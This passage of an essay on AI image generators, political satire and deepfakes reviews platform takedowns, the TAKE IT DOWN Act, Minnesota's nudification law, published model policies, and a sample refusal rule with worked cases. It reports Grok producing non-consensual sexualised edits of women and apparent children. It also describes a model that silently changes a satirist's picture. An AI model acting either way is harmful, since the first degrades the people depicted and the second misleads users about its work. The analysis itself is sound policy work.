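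A face match shows only that a face is present, not that the clip is a joke, and it may also pick up genuine footage. YouTube's reviewers are supposed to consider parody before they remove anything, but many complaints may never reach them. YouTube may first give the uploader time to act, which was 48 hours when it introduced these requests in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. If the uploader deletes the clip, YouTube closes the complaint. Because YouTube suspends accounts for privacy violations, a nervous comedian may delete a lawful parody before anyone has judged it, and nobody will record the removal as an error.

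YouTube would do better to review whether a clip is parody first, and contact the uploader only if the clip seems likely to fail that review. This would mean more work for YouTube on each complaint, and clips of private people might need faster treatment.

TikTok's systems look for "highly similar versions" of videos it has removed, so they could also flag a news report about a fake or a comedian's response to it. Meta's promise after a Board ruling is narrower and covers identical content "in the same context", where technically possible.

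It also matters who can report a post. In a June 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board recommended letting trusted friends or relatives report sexualised deepfakes on a victim's behalf (*Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*). That makes sense for intimate images but would work badly for political satire, because a politician has thousands of supporters willing to report on their behalf. Hundreds of users reported the Magyar video (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*), which is better evidence of his popularity than of whether the clip deceived anyone.

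### What a developer can judge in advance

A developer can assess most of YouTube's six factors before a clip exists. It knows the clip will be synthetic, and the prompt or an uploaded photo usually reveals whom the clip depicts and whether it shows them committing a crime or endorsing something. The developer can check how realistic the finished video is. It can also put a disclosure inside the frame, but can't stop others from removing it. Parody is the hardest factor to assess, because a model can recognise a singing prime minister and a collapsing bridge but not a joke that depends on the caption or on an account's running gag.

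A model can also judge what the person says. The Board removed the councillor's video because of one sentence about refugees, and anyone who asked a model for that video would have had to supply or describe that sentence. The Turkish meme is harder to judge, but understanding it required only the picture and some knowledge of Turkish politics, which a current model is likely to have. If the model is unsure, it can ask the user to explain the joke, which takes a few seconds and is much less trouble than an appeal.

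Captions, reposts, audience reactions and complaints all come after a model has made an image or video, and only a platform can respond to them. A model that refused every picture someone could post with a dishonest caption would have to refuse all of them, since the Biden post needed only real footage and a simple edit.

The campaigner's case falls between the two. A developer could see that a user had uploaded a news interview with a young woman and wanted her to announce a job and eat junk food, but might not know who she was or that the job was invented. The developer could still treat her as a private person because the model didn't recognise her, and refuse to make her say false things about herself. If she turned out to be a health minister with a record that merited satire, the user could explain that and try again.

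## Limits that satire does not lift

A user could change a developer's answer about the health campaigner by explaining who she was, but a few requests should be refused whatever the explanation and however good the joke. Parody is mostly a defense against the complaint that an image or video deceives people. It does not excuse a sexual picture that degrades a real person, and it is a weak defense when serious damage can result even if only a few people are fooled, as with a fake official who gives the wrong date for an election.

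Fixed limits block some good satire along with the abuse. The loss varies a lot between limits, and people argue about it most over sexual images.

### What Grok produced

In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for editing pictures on X. Users began asking it to put women in bikinis or less, often in public replies to the women's own photos, and Grok posted the results. Musk replied with laughing emojis to some of the pictures, including one of himself in a bikini. Unlike Musk, the women had no choice in whether their pictures were treated as a joke.

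The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office later cited this estimate in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The *New York Times* made a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

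Neither figure is a count of victims. The campaign group's count included images of people in swimwear and underwear, and it didn't separate edited photos of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. Even if only one image in a hundred showed a real woman who had not agreed to it, that would be 30,000 such images in under two weeks.

On January 9 xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Within a week X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, though Grok still produced sexualised pictures in most of the tests Reuters reporters later ran. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened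 investigations.

Families whose daughters' photos had allegedly been used then sued, as did a British MP who had criticised Musk. The MP sued over fake images that showed someone drugging her for a sexual assault, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Such images make no point about her politics, though a user could call them political satire because their target is a politician.

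### Labels and sexual deepfakes

Most people don't think a label excuses a sexual deepfake. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked a representative sample of American adults about pornographic and non-pornographic deepfake videos, some of them labeled as fictional. The label made the non-pornographic videos seem much less wrongful but did not do the same for the pornographic ones, which participants overwhelmingly wanted to make a crime. In a follow-up study, people judged deepfake pornography to be as blameworthy as sharing someone's real intimate pictures without consent.

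These results show what people condemn, not what victims suffer. The participants may also have trusted labels on non-sexual fakes too much, since viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments kept relying on a fake confession after a warning. Still, the contrast is consistent with deception being the main wrong in non-sexual fake videos and degradation the main wrong in sexual ones.

In *"Violation of My Body"* (2024), Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine deepfakes of themselves. Participants strongly opposed anyone making such pictures without their consent, especially sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more. The survey didn't test whether labels would change these views, but it suggests that many people feel wronged as soon as the picture is made, which is the stage a developer controls.

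### Two laws with different targets

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, is mainly about publication. It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish a realistic nude or sexual fake of an identifiable adult online without consent, if three further conditions hold:

- the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern; and
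- the publisher intends to cause harm, or does cause it.

A fake is covered only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't tell it from an authentic picture. The offence carries up to two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor, for whom the conditions are stricter.

Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This duty has no exception for matters of public concern, and the Act gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal. When Donald Trump urged Congress to pass the bill, he said he would use it for himself too, claiming that nobody gets treated worse online. Digital-rights groups had already warned that powerful people could use the takedown process against lawful criticism.

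Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person pictured.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Minnesota's nudification law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | People who publish the image; platforms that don't remove it | Owners of the service that makes it |
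| What the image shows | Genitals, pubic area, anus, female nipple or sexual conduct | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast |
| Consent of the person depicted | Prevents liability | Not mentioned |
| Knowledge required | Knowing publication | None stated |
| Maximum penalty | Prison | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | On hold during xAI's appeal |

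### Minnesota's case and its critics

Legislators heard from three women whose friend had made pornographic fakes of them and dozens of others from ordinary photos. One missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify the other victims. Another said she would have to tell prospective employers about the pictures because she didn't know where they had gone. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues for preventing such images from being made, because laws against sharing them come too late for people in this position. It also says that more than half of victims never learn who made the images.

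xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, first on July 31 and again on September 4. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. He left the free-speech issues open, writing that they "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges gave no reasons, so their order reveals little about whether they think the law is constitutional.

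xAI's complaint includes pictures that it says the law would forbid. One, which Trump himself posted, shows him, the vice president and several cabinet members in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool, according to News From The States. Another shows the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The statutory term "breast" isn't limited to women, so a bare male chest could count.

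The state replies that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because nobody could reasonably take a parody as stating actual facts. That doesn't fit the statute well, because the legal test is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene. Nobody thinks Pritzker entered a sumo ring, but someone could well assume that he looks like that without a shirt. The German constitutional court made the same distinction about Ron Sommer's face in the montage of him on the crumbling "T".

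The state's own brief also weakens the claim. It argues that a satirist may make a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman as long as they don't use an automatic tool, and suggests Photoshop. If the law exempted all satire, the satirist could use an automatic tool. The law does exempt services that require a user's "technical skill", but this helps a professional artist much more than someone making a joke on their phone.

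The broad list of body parts serves a purpose, because a ban limited to genitals and female nipples would have missed many of Grok's bikini pictures. But the list does not distinguish a bikini edited onto a classmate from swimming trunks on a president.

Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) compares the law with an earlier Minnesota statute on sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld the earlier statute in 2020 because legislators had written it narrowly, with exemptions for cases unlikely to cause harm. The new law has no exemption for consent, so a service may not digitally undress an adult even if she asks it to and provides her own photo. The state answers that she can take a nude photo instead. That is true, and the loss is small, but it doesn't show that anyone is harmed.

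### What a toolmaker has to know

A company can be liable under Minnesota's law even if it did not know about an image and was not careless. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff called this "basically strict liability" on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), because a company could owe the full penalty even if it had tried to prevent the use. Minnesota's election deepfake law, by contrast, covers only people who know or reasonably should know that they are spreading a deepfake, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

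xAI argues that the law would punish companies that already forbid nudification and enforce their rules. It reports suspending 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sending 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. The state uses these numbers against xAI, arguing that a company able to count the abuse on its product can't claim ignorance of it.

This answer works for xAI, but the law applies equally to a small developer whose filter fails once. A developer facing $500,000 per image, however careful it had been, would be wise to refuse images of swimmers and sumo wrestlers too. Requiring actual knowledge would be too lenient, because companies could protect themselves by not looking for failures. A better test would be whether the company took reasonable precautions and promptly fixed failures once it learned of them. That resembles the negligence a private person usually has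 to prove in a defamation case.

The state also makes a broader argument, that xAI has no free-speech interest here because Grok is a tool and only its users speak. If that argument succeeds, the dispute over knowledge would matter less. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling.

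### South Park's naked president

On July 23, 2025, an episode of the cartoon *South Park* ended with what looked like footage of Trump walking through a desert and undressing until he was naked. A narrator praised his devotion to the country, and his very small penis, which had eyes, endorsed the message. In the story, the townspeople make this advertisement for Trump as part of a settlement after he sues the town. Paramount, whose channel broadcasts the show, had just paid $16 million to settle a real lawsuit by Trump.

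This is plainly political satire. It mocks a president for his vanity and his use of lawsuits, and the show's own parent company for giving in. The realism is part of the joke, because viewers expect crude cut-out animation. A flat ban on realistic nudity would still block it.

The case for an exception is that none of the usual harms seems to apply. Nobody took the clip for real footage, and it wasn't made to arouse anyone. Artists have often shown rulers naked to make them look less powerful. In 2016 an activist group put naked statues of Trump in five American cities. An exception could cover only non-sexual nudity of heads of government in obviously absurd scenes.

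Those conditions are much easier to write than to apply. Trey Parker, one of the show's creators, has said that producers wanted to blur the penis and that giving it eyes kept it on screen. A stranger could crop out the eyes and keep a realistic nude. The exception would also have to cover women who lead governments, and requests about them are likely to be much uglier. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image models adapted to depict particular people. Of the 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women, and many were apparently intended for sexual images. A user who wants to humiliate a female prime minister can easily add a political caption, and a developer that allowed the naked Trump but refused a similar image of her would be accused of bias whatever its reasons.

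The flat ban hurts amateurs the most. Parker and his co-creator Matt Stone own a company that makes deepfakes, so they don't need a public image model. Someone without a studio loses the chance to make a joke. A mistaken exception harms the person depicted, who can't take the picture back once it has spread.

On balance the ban is better, provided it is narrower than Minnesota's. It should cover sexual images and realistic nudity but not a man's bare chest, so that it still allows the reflecting pool and the sumo wrestlers. It should also allow a nonsexual drawing of a naked emperor. The ban would still block the *South Park* clip, which is a real loss, and a developer should admit that instead of pretending the clip isn't satire.

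### Sexualised minors

No similar argument supports an exception for anyone under 18. A sexual image of a real child harms that child even if everyone knows it is fake, and US law can treat a realistic one as child pornography even if software made it. The boys described in material given to Minnesota's legislators may well have thought it was funny to make explicit fakes of classmates and pass them around on the school bus.

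The limit on sexualised images of children should cover drawings as well as realistic images, and childlike versions of adults. It restricts almost no satire. Someone attacking a church that covered up abuse can still draw the bishop burning the files. The main risk to legitimate work is a filter that reacts to bare skin, which might block a drawing of a president as a toddler in a nappy even though nothing in it is sexualised.

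### Fraud, voting and violence

Fraudulent impersonation takes money from people who don't notice the joke. The mock advertisement for Kerosene perfume was harmless partly because nobody could buy the perfume. If the user added a working payment link, the same video could cheat the singer's fans, even with a small "parody" label. A charity that teaches people to spot scams might want a realistic example, but it can use an invented celebrity or a real one who agrees to take part.

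False voting instructions do similar damage. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, an American, posted images that were made to look like Hillary Clinton advertisements and told her supporters to vote by text message. Prosecutors counted texts from at least 4,900 phone numbers to the number shown, though some of the senders were probably just curious. Mackey's defenders called the posts jokes. A jury convicted him of conspiring against people's right to vote, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he had agreed on a plan with anyone else.

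Turning an image that gives a false polling date into a cartoon, as ChatGPT now does with some election pictures, doesn't fix it, because the date is still wrong. The limit should depend on whether a voter could act on the instruction. An image of a senator telling his opponents to post their ballots to the moon is safe because nobody could do it. The old joke that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday is harder to judge, because voting on Wednesday sounds possible. Under a fixed limit, a model would refuse to put that joke next to a real candidate's face, which is a small loss.

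Incitement needs the most care, because satire is often violent. American law punishes it only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to do so. A developer can't know whether an angry crowd will be watching, so it has to look for a call to action in the clip itself. A model should refuse to make a realistic video of a preacher telling followers to burn down a named mosque tonight, even if the user is mocking the preacher, because a few viewers could believe it and act before anyone corrects it. A picture of a president losing a sword fight contains no such call. In 2017 the comedian Kathy Griffin posed with a fake severed head of Trump. The image was gruesome and she lost work over it, but it wasn't a call to attack him. A ban on all violence against leaders would also rule out most modern-dress productions of *Julius Caesar*.

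### Humiliating private people

One unkind picture of a colleague may be a bad joke, but forty of them, made over a month and sent round the office, are a campaign against her. Labelling the pictures as fake doesn't help, because everyone there may already know that they are.

People no longer have to be well known to be targeted. Hawkins and colleagues found models made to depict Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The women who testified in Minnesota were targeted by someone they had trusted for years, which suggests that a developer shouldn't treat a user's friendship with the subject as evidence of consent.

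This limit is the hardest to apply because the harm can come from repetition. A user who asks for one picture of a friend falling into his own birthday cake has probably done nothing wrong. A user who returns every day with a photo of the same woman, to make her look fat, drunk or stupid, should be stopped, even though a reviewer might approve each picture separately. A developer can see that pattern only by looking across a user's requests, which reduces that user's privacy.

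It could also catch people with a fair grievance. A tenant who draws his landlord as Scrooge every week until the heating works is using sustained ridicule for a good purpose. His pictures are about what the landlord did and would make no sense with someone else's face in them. The pictures of the colleague are about her body and her intelligence, and they serve only to make the office laugh at her.

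## Writing the rule

The fixed limits settle only a small share of requests for satire. Most users want something closer to the prime minister's confession, and a developer needs a written rule for those requests. The rule has to be short enough for a model to apply in seconds and clear enough for an outsider to check the result.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, but neither company says much in them about satirical pictures.

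OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) addresses satire with a text example. A user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics, and the model invents an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI comments that "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". That is right about the user, who asked for a fake number, but someone who later sees the number without the article may well expect it to be true, as may someone who sees only a cropped clip of a satirical video.

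OpenAI tells its models not to mislead third parties by default, but a user can override this with an explicit instruction. OpenAI leaves most misuse of finished content to its usage policies.

Other parts of the Model Spec are useful for a rule on satire:

- OpenAI allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", but not content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group.
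- A model shouldn't insult people gratuitously, but a user can ask for a roast.
- A model may not demean people for their race, religion or another protected trait, even if a user asks it to.
- A model that speaks aloud has to use a preset voice, so it can't reply in a copy of a senator's.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's chapter on limits contains no rule about when a model may show a real person's face. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later updates, which mainly concern teenagers and how models handle false premises. The closest thing to a likeness rule is still the usage policies' ban on pictures that "could confuse authenticity".

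Anthropic's January 2026 *Claude's Constitution* is the company's "final authority" on how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it might not cover an image generator. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

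Two of Anthropic's principles for Claude also apply to satire. Its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so persuasive writing or role-play that a user requests doesn't count as lying. It also tells Claude not to pass off a watered-down result as the full one. Neither principle settles what to do when the user knows a clip is fake but the eventual audience doesn't.

### Bright lines or judgment

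A bright-line rule, such as "no realistic images of politicians", depends on one fact that is easy to check. Guided judgment gives the model several factors to weigh.

Bright lines produce the same answer every time, and users can't argue a model out of them. OpenAI gives an example of bad behaviour in which a model agrees to write explicit content because the user has made "a really good case" for it. Satirists often have a good case, as the *South Park* clip shows, so a limit that gave way to good arguments would soon stop being a bright line.

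Bright-line rules work badly for ordinary satire. A ban on realistic images of politicians blocks a picture of a president riding a dragon, and a ban on invented speech blocks every parody song. A narrower rule, such as a ban on fake confessions, blocks less satire but allows a realistic picture of a minister pocketing an envelope of cash.

A model that uses judgment can tell these requests apart, though with some inconsistency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company still writes detailed policies for very capable models because intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values, and a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or what will happen to its output. OpenAI therefore combines a small set of hard rules with lists of considerations for grey areas and worked examples near the boundary. It compares this approach to a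 constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters didn't foresee.

That is a good model for satire, because people who agree on a principle often disagree about a particular picture. If a developer publishes its worked examples, users can also check whether a refusal was a mistake. It is probably best to have bright-line rules for the fixed limits and for realistic confessions to serious crimes, and to use guided judgment for everything else.

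### A sample rule

The following rule is an illustration and not any company's policy. It consists of instructions to the model.

1. Refuse anything that breaks a fixed limit, such as a sexual image of a real person or a false voting date that someone could act on. No explanation from the user changes this.
2. Imagine someone who sees the picture or clip with no caption, title or account name. Decide whether a sensible viewer could believe that the event happened. Consider how plausible the event is, how realistic the picture looks, and what inside the frame gives the joke away. Then set the absurd parts aside and check whether a believable factual claim about the person remains.
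3. If no sensible viewer would believe it and the person has a public role, make it. Don't judge whether the joke is fair or funny.
4. If a sensible viewer could believe it, consider the damage. If a mistaken belief would do little harm, make the picture and add a visible mark. Otherwise offer a version that nobody would believe. In close cases, favour jokes about what the person has done in public. Never make a realistic confession to a serious crime.
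5. If the person has no public role, make the picture only if they would probably be happy with it, or if it is an obvious joke about something they did in public.
6. Tell the user about any change to what they asked for.
7. Give the same answer whatever the person's party, country or relationship with the developer.

Models shouldn't add the factors up into a score, because one very strong sign of a joke can be enough. A cartoon may show a plausible event, for example, and a picture of an impossible event may be photorealistic. A damaging claim that viewers would believe is still a problem, no matter how many silly details surround it.

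A prime minister has to put up with far more mockery than a shopkeeper, but a believable fake of a prime minister can also do far more damage. Step 3 therefore gives satirists a lot of freedom with powerful people, but step 4 gives them no extra freedom to fool anyone.

Plausibility depends on the person as well as the event. A realistic picture of most presidents riding a horse shirtless would be an obvious joke, but Vladimir Putin has posed for such photographs. A model that can search the news should check before assuming that something is too strange to be true.

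### A joke that survives reposting

Step 2 leaves out the caption because people often drop it when they repost, as happened with the Marcos reel and the Harris video. If the caption is the only sign of a joke, the developer has made a convincing fake and is relying on everyone who reposts it to keep the caption.

The sign that a video is satire should be part of the action. When someone crops a wide video for a phone, a funny detail at the edge of the frame can disappear as easily as a label in the corner. In the video of the prime minister and the bridge, a tight crop would keep the singing but might cut out the falling bridge.

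A developer can check a finished clip by cropping it to the face, muting it, listening to the sound alone and watching a few seconds from the middle. If any of these versions looks or sounds like a real event, the model can move the joke closer to the speaker or into the words.

This does rule out some good jokes. A sketch might begin as an ordinary press conference and turn absurd only after forty seconds, so someone could clip the opening and have convincing footage. Giving the minister a banana for a microphone from the start would prevent this, but it would also spoil the surprise.

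A determined editor can remove any sign of satire, for example by replacing the banana with a microphone. That person is making a new fake, and could have started from footage of a real press conference instead. The developer can do more about people who repost carelessly or crop out a label, which takes no skill.

### How the model can respond

Most requests for satire are harmless, so the model should usually make the picture. Treating every politician's face as a reason for caution will drive away satirists without protecting anyone.

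When a picture would be believable and damaging, the model can propose a more obvious exaggeration or a drawn style. OpenAI calls this general approach "safe completion", which means explaining briefly what the model won't do and then helping as far as it can. In one of its examples, the model declines to help a user copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, but offers to help with the insurer. A proposal to a satirist should likewise keep the point of the joke. If the joke accuses a minister of taking bribes, the new picture should still make that accusation.

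A visible mark suits pictures that might fool a few people without doing much harm. It works best close to the face, where it is hard to crop out, and it should be small enough not to cover the joke. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that a mark isn't enough for a fake confession.

OpenAI is wary of questions, and comments on one example that "The assistant shouldn't ask questions to determine whether to refuse or comply". This makes sense, because a dishonest user who is asked "Do you promise this is a joke?" will say yes. But a question about the joke itself can be useful if the answer changes the picture or gives the model something to look up. Suppose a user uploads a man's photo and wants a cartoon of him asleep at work. The model could ask what the occasion is. If the man is retiring, it can write "Happy retirement" across the cartoon, which makes it a better card and harder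 to use against him.

A model should refuse only when a request crosses one of the fixed limits, or when the user turns down every version that wouldn't deceive people. The refusal should be short and shouldn't moralise, for example by lecturing a user on civility for wanting to mock a politician.

The model should never change a joke without telling the user. Suppose a satirist asks for a picture of a minister cutting the ribbon on a new hospital that has no roof, and a cautious model adds the roof without saying so. The picture now flatters the minister, and the satirist might post it without noticing. If they do notice, they can't tell whether the change was a mistake or deliberate, so they can't usefully complain. The developer is also likely to count the request as a success, because the user received a picture.

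OpenAI already tells its models to change only what the user asks them to change in a text, and the same standard makes sense for pictures. If the model tells the satirist about the roof, the satirist can argue, accept it or use another tool. An invisible watermark doesn't alter the joke, so a general notice in the product is enough.

### Eight requests

Suppose a transport minister has spent a year promising that the trains will run on time, but they still run late. Each request below changes one thing about an earlier request.

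| | Request | What changes | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A realistic photo of the minister asleep in parliament during a debate on late trains | Starting point | Propose a drawing or a clearer exaggeration | Politicians do fall asleep in debates, so the photo would look like proof of neglect |
| 2 | The same scene as a newspaper cartoon | Realism, from 1 | Make it | Viewers know that a cartoonist invented the scene |
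| 3 | A realistic photo of her asleep in a hammock slung between two moving trains | Plausibility, from 1 | Make it | Nobody would believe it happened |
| 4 | Request 1, but skeletons holding train tickets fill the seats around her | Cue inside the frame, from 1 | Make it | The skeletons are close to her face and show that the whole scene is invented |
| 5 | Request 1, but she is yawning | Damage if believed, from 1 | Make it with a visible mark | Some people may believe it, but a yawn won't end her career |
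| 6 | A cartoon of a railway ticket clerk asleep at his window, from an uploaded photo | Public role, from 2 | Ask what the occasion is | It could be a friendly card or part of a campaign against him |
| 7 | The same cartoon, after the clerk boasted on television that he sleeps through the morning rush | Link to public conduct, from 6 | Make it | The joke is about something he chose to say in public |
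| 8 | Request 1, but the minister belongs to the other main party | Party, from 1 | Propose a drawing or a clearer exaggeration | Party makes no difference |

The first row is the most debatable, because cartoonists have traditionally drawn sleeping politicians and being caught asleep isn't a crime. But a photograph of a minister asleep in a debate about her own failures could easily lead the evening news, and she would have trouble proving that it never happened. The user can still make the joke in any of the forms described in the next three rows.

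If the debate in the fifth row was about a rail crash that killed thirty people, even a yawn would look like contempt for the dead, and the model should treat that case like the first row.

### Should fine art get an exception?

In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's developer forum, tong-118 proposed a simpler approach, in which OpenAI would treat traditional fine art of public figures more leniently than photorealistic pictures of them because the artistic context and the potential for deception are different. Another member replied that deepfakes of public figures made this a hard line for the company to draw. A third participant, Mark G., passed the idea to the team as a feature request but made no promises.

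The proposal is appealing because it is much easier to judge whether a picture looks like a photograph than whether a joke has a serious point. Letting a model draw politicians freely also allows a whole tradition of caricature at little risk. The second row of the table depends on the same idea.

"Fine art" is the wrong category because the risk falls when viewers can see that a person made the picture up, and a crude doodle shows this as well as an oil painting does. Some fine art doesn't show it, since photorealist painters make their work look like photographs. tong-118 also presents the exception as a way to support professional artists, but amateurs need it more, because professionals can paint the picture themselves.

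A drawing can also be mistaken for a record of a real event. Many courts don't allow cameras, so news organisations send artists to sketch the trial. A pastel sketch of the transport minister in the dock would look like news coverage of a real trial. The same goes for a police sketch of a suspect. The model would have to apply step 2 to these images even though they are drawings.

A painted style doesn't make an image less degrading either, so a painted sexual image of a real person would still break a fixed limit. A user could also ask one model for a painting and another for a photographic version of it. The second model's developer would then have to apply its own rule, so developers have a reason to judge uploaded paintings by what the finished picture will look like.

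The larger problem is that a rule exempting visibly drawn pictures but restricting photorealistic ones would block satire like the hammock between the trains. It would also block most of the satire that *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found, which was photorealistic but too absurd to mislead. A developer should therefore allow visibly drawn satire more readily, but keep judging photorealistic satire by what viewers would believe.

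### Real words in a fake video

Shortly after a US government shutdown began in October 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us". He was explaining that his party had prepared for a fight over health care. On October 17 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a 30-second ad in which a realistic fake of Schumer smiles and repeats the line. The ad carried the committee's logo and a small label saying that AI had generated it. The committee's communications director told critics that AI was here to stay and that campaigns should adapt or lose.

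The committee had a better defence than most makers of deepfakes, because Schumer really had said the words. Television documentaries use actors to read out real letters and transcripts, and few people object. Schumer was also one of the most powerful politicians in the country, and the advertisement was about how he was doing his job.

But Schumer gave the quotation in an interview, and no camera recorded him grinning as he repeated it. The fake added an expression and a tone of voice, which conveyed most of the accusation that he enjoyed the shutdown while other people suffered from it. Viewers had no way to tell that only the words were real. The German constitutional court raised the same problem about Ron Sommer's face.

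Under the sample rule, a model would decline to make this clip and propose an alternative, such as the quotation on screen beside an ordinary photograph of Schumer, or a scene of him opening champagne on the Capitol steps each time a calendar page falls. This is a close call, and someone who thinks accurate words matter most could reasonably allow the video with a large, permanent mark.

### A sombrero and a cloned voice

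On September 29, 2025, hours after meeting congressional leaders about the coming shutdown, Donald Trump posted an altered video of Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, speaking to reporters outside the White House. A fake Schumer voice, swearing heavily, says that voters have deserted the Democrats and that the party wants to give undocumented immigrants free health care to win their votes. Jeffries stands beside Schumer in a cartoonish sombrero and moustache while mariachi music plays. Jeffries called the video racist, and Vice President JD Vance said he thought it was funny.

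Deception isn't the main problem here. Viewers can tell from the sombrero that someone has altered the picture, and no party leader would say those things to a row of microphones. The audio is more likely to deceive people if it's shared without the picture, though the swearing would still make most listeners suspicious. Without the absurd parts, the video is an accusation about Democrats' motives on health care, which is a normal subject for political argument.

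The costume is a separate matter because it made Mexican immigrants the target of the joke. Jeffries, whose face was used, is a Black congressman from Brooklyn with no particular connection to Mexico. A developer whose general rules forbid demeaning people for their ethnicity, as OpenAI's do, has to apply those rules to satire too.

The best response would be to offer the same scene without the ethnic costume and tell the user about the change. Schumer could still make his absurd confession while Jeffries holds up a sign reading "Votes wanted". Some users will find this fussy, since people often wear sombreros to parties. But the altered scene keeps nearly all of the political attack, which an outright refusal would not.

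### The arrest photograph

On January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St. Paul, Minnesota. The protesters objected that one of the church's pastors worked for the federal immigration enforcement agency. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. Soon afterwards the White House posted the same photograph, altered so that she appears to be sobbing. The post called her a far-left agitator and didn't disclose the change. When people objected, a White House spokesman wrote that "the memes will continue".

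The *New York Times* then asked Gemini and Grok to alter Noem's photograph, and both produced pictures nearly identical to the White House's. This is therefore a problem for developers too.

Calling the picture a meme doesn't make it satire. It contains no exaggeration a viewer could notice, and it appeared on an official account that people rely on for news of what the government has done. Many viewers must have concluded that Levy Armstrong broke down when agents arrested her. She was facing federal charges at the time, and the picture made her look weak and perhaps ashamed.

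Under the sample rule, a model should clearly refuse to add the tears, because the event is plausible, the picture is realistic, nothing in the frame suggests a joke, and the damage falls on someone with far less power than the speaker. The model could offer a cartoon of her crying instead, which would be just as unkind but wouldn't be mistaken for a record of her arrest.

The request would have been easy to recognise. A user uploads an obvious news photograph of an agent holding a woman's arm and asks for one small, realistic change to her face, whereas satirists usually want viewers to notice their changes.

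### Should officials face a stricter rule?

The arrest photograph is a good reason to hold governments to a higher standard. People depend on governments for accurate records of arrests, court cases and emergencies, and every official fake makes those records less trustworthy. A government can also prosecute the person it is mocking. Protections for satire have traditionally been for people who make fun of the powerful, and the First Amendment exists to restrain the government, so a government department has a weak claim to the same protection when it ridicules a citizen.

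A stricter rule for officials would be hard to enforce. A developer usually can't tell who is typing, and a press officer who faces the rule at work can open a personal account at home. Checking everyone's identity would harm anonymous satirists more than officials. It is also hard to decide who counts as an official. Trump posted the sombrero video on his own account, and the committee that made the Schumer advertisement is part of a political party, not the government. A politician who mocks a rival of similar rank is taking part in ordinary politics, and the rival can answer back.

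It would be simpler to apply the stricter standard to a type of picture. A model could refuse all requests for changes that viewers wouldn't notice in a photograph or recording of an official act, such as an arrest, a vote or a military operation. This would have blocked the picture of Levy Armstrong without requiring the developer to identify the White House as the user. A user could still show the president signing a bill with a crayon the size of a broom, because viewers would notice the change.

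Developers also sell directly to government departments, and in those cases they know who the customer is. A contract could forbid a department's staff to make realistic altered pictures of identifiable citizens. The department would lose little by agreeing, since it has no good reason to make them.

### The same rule for every party and country

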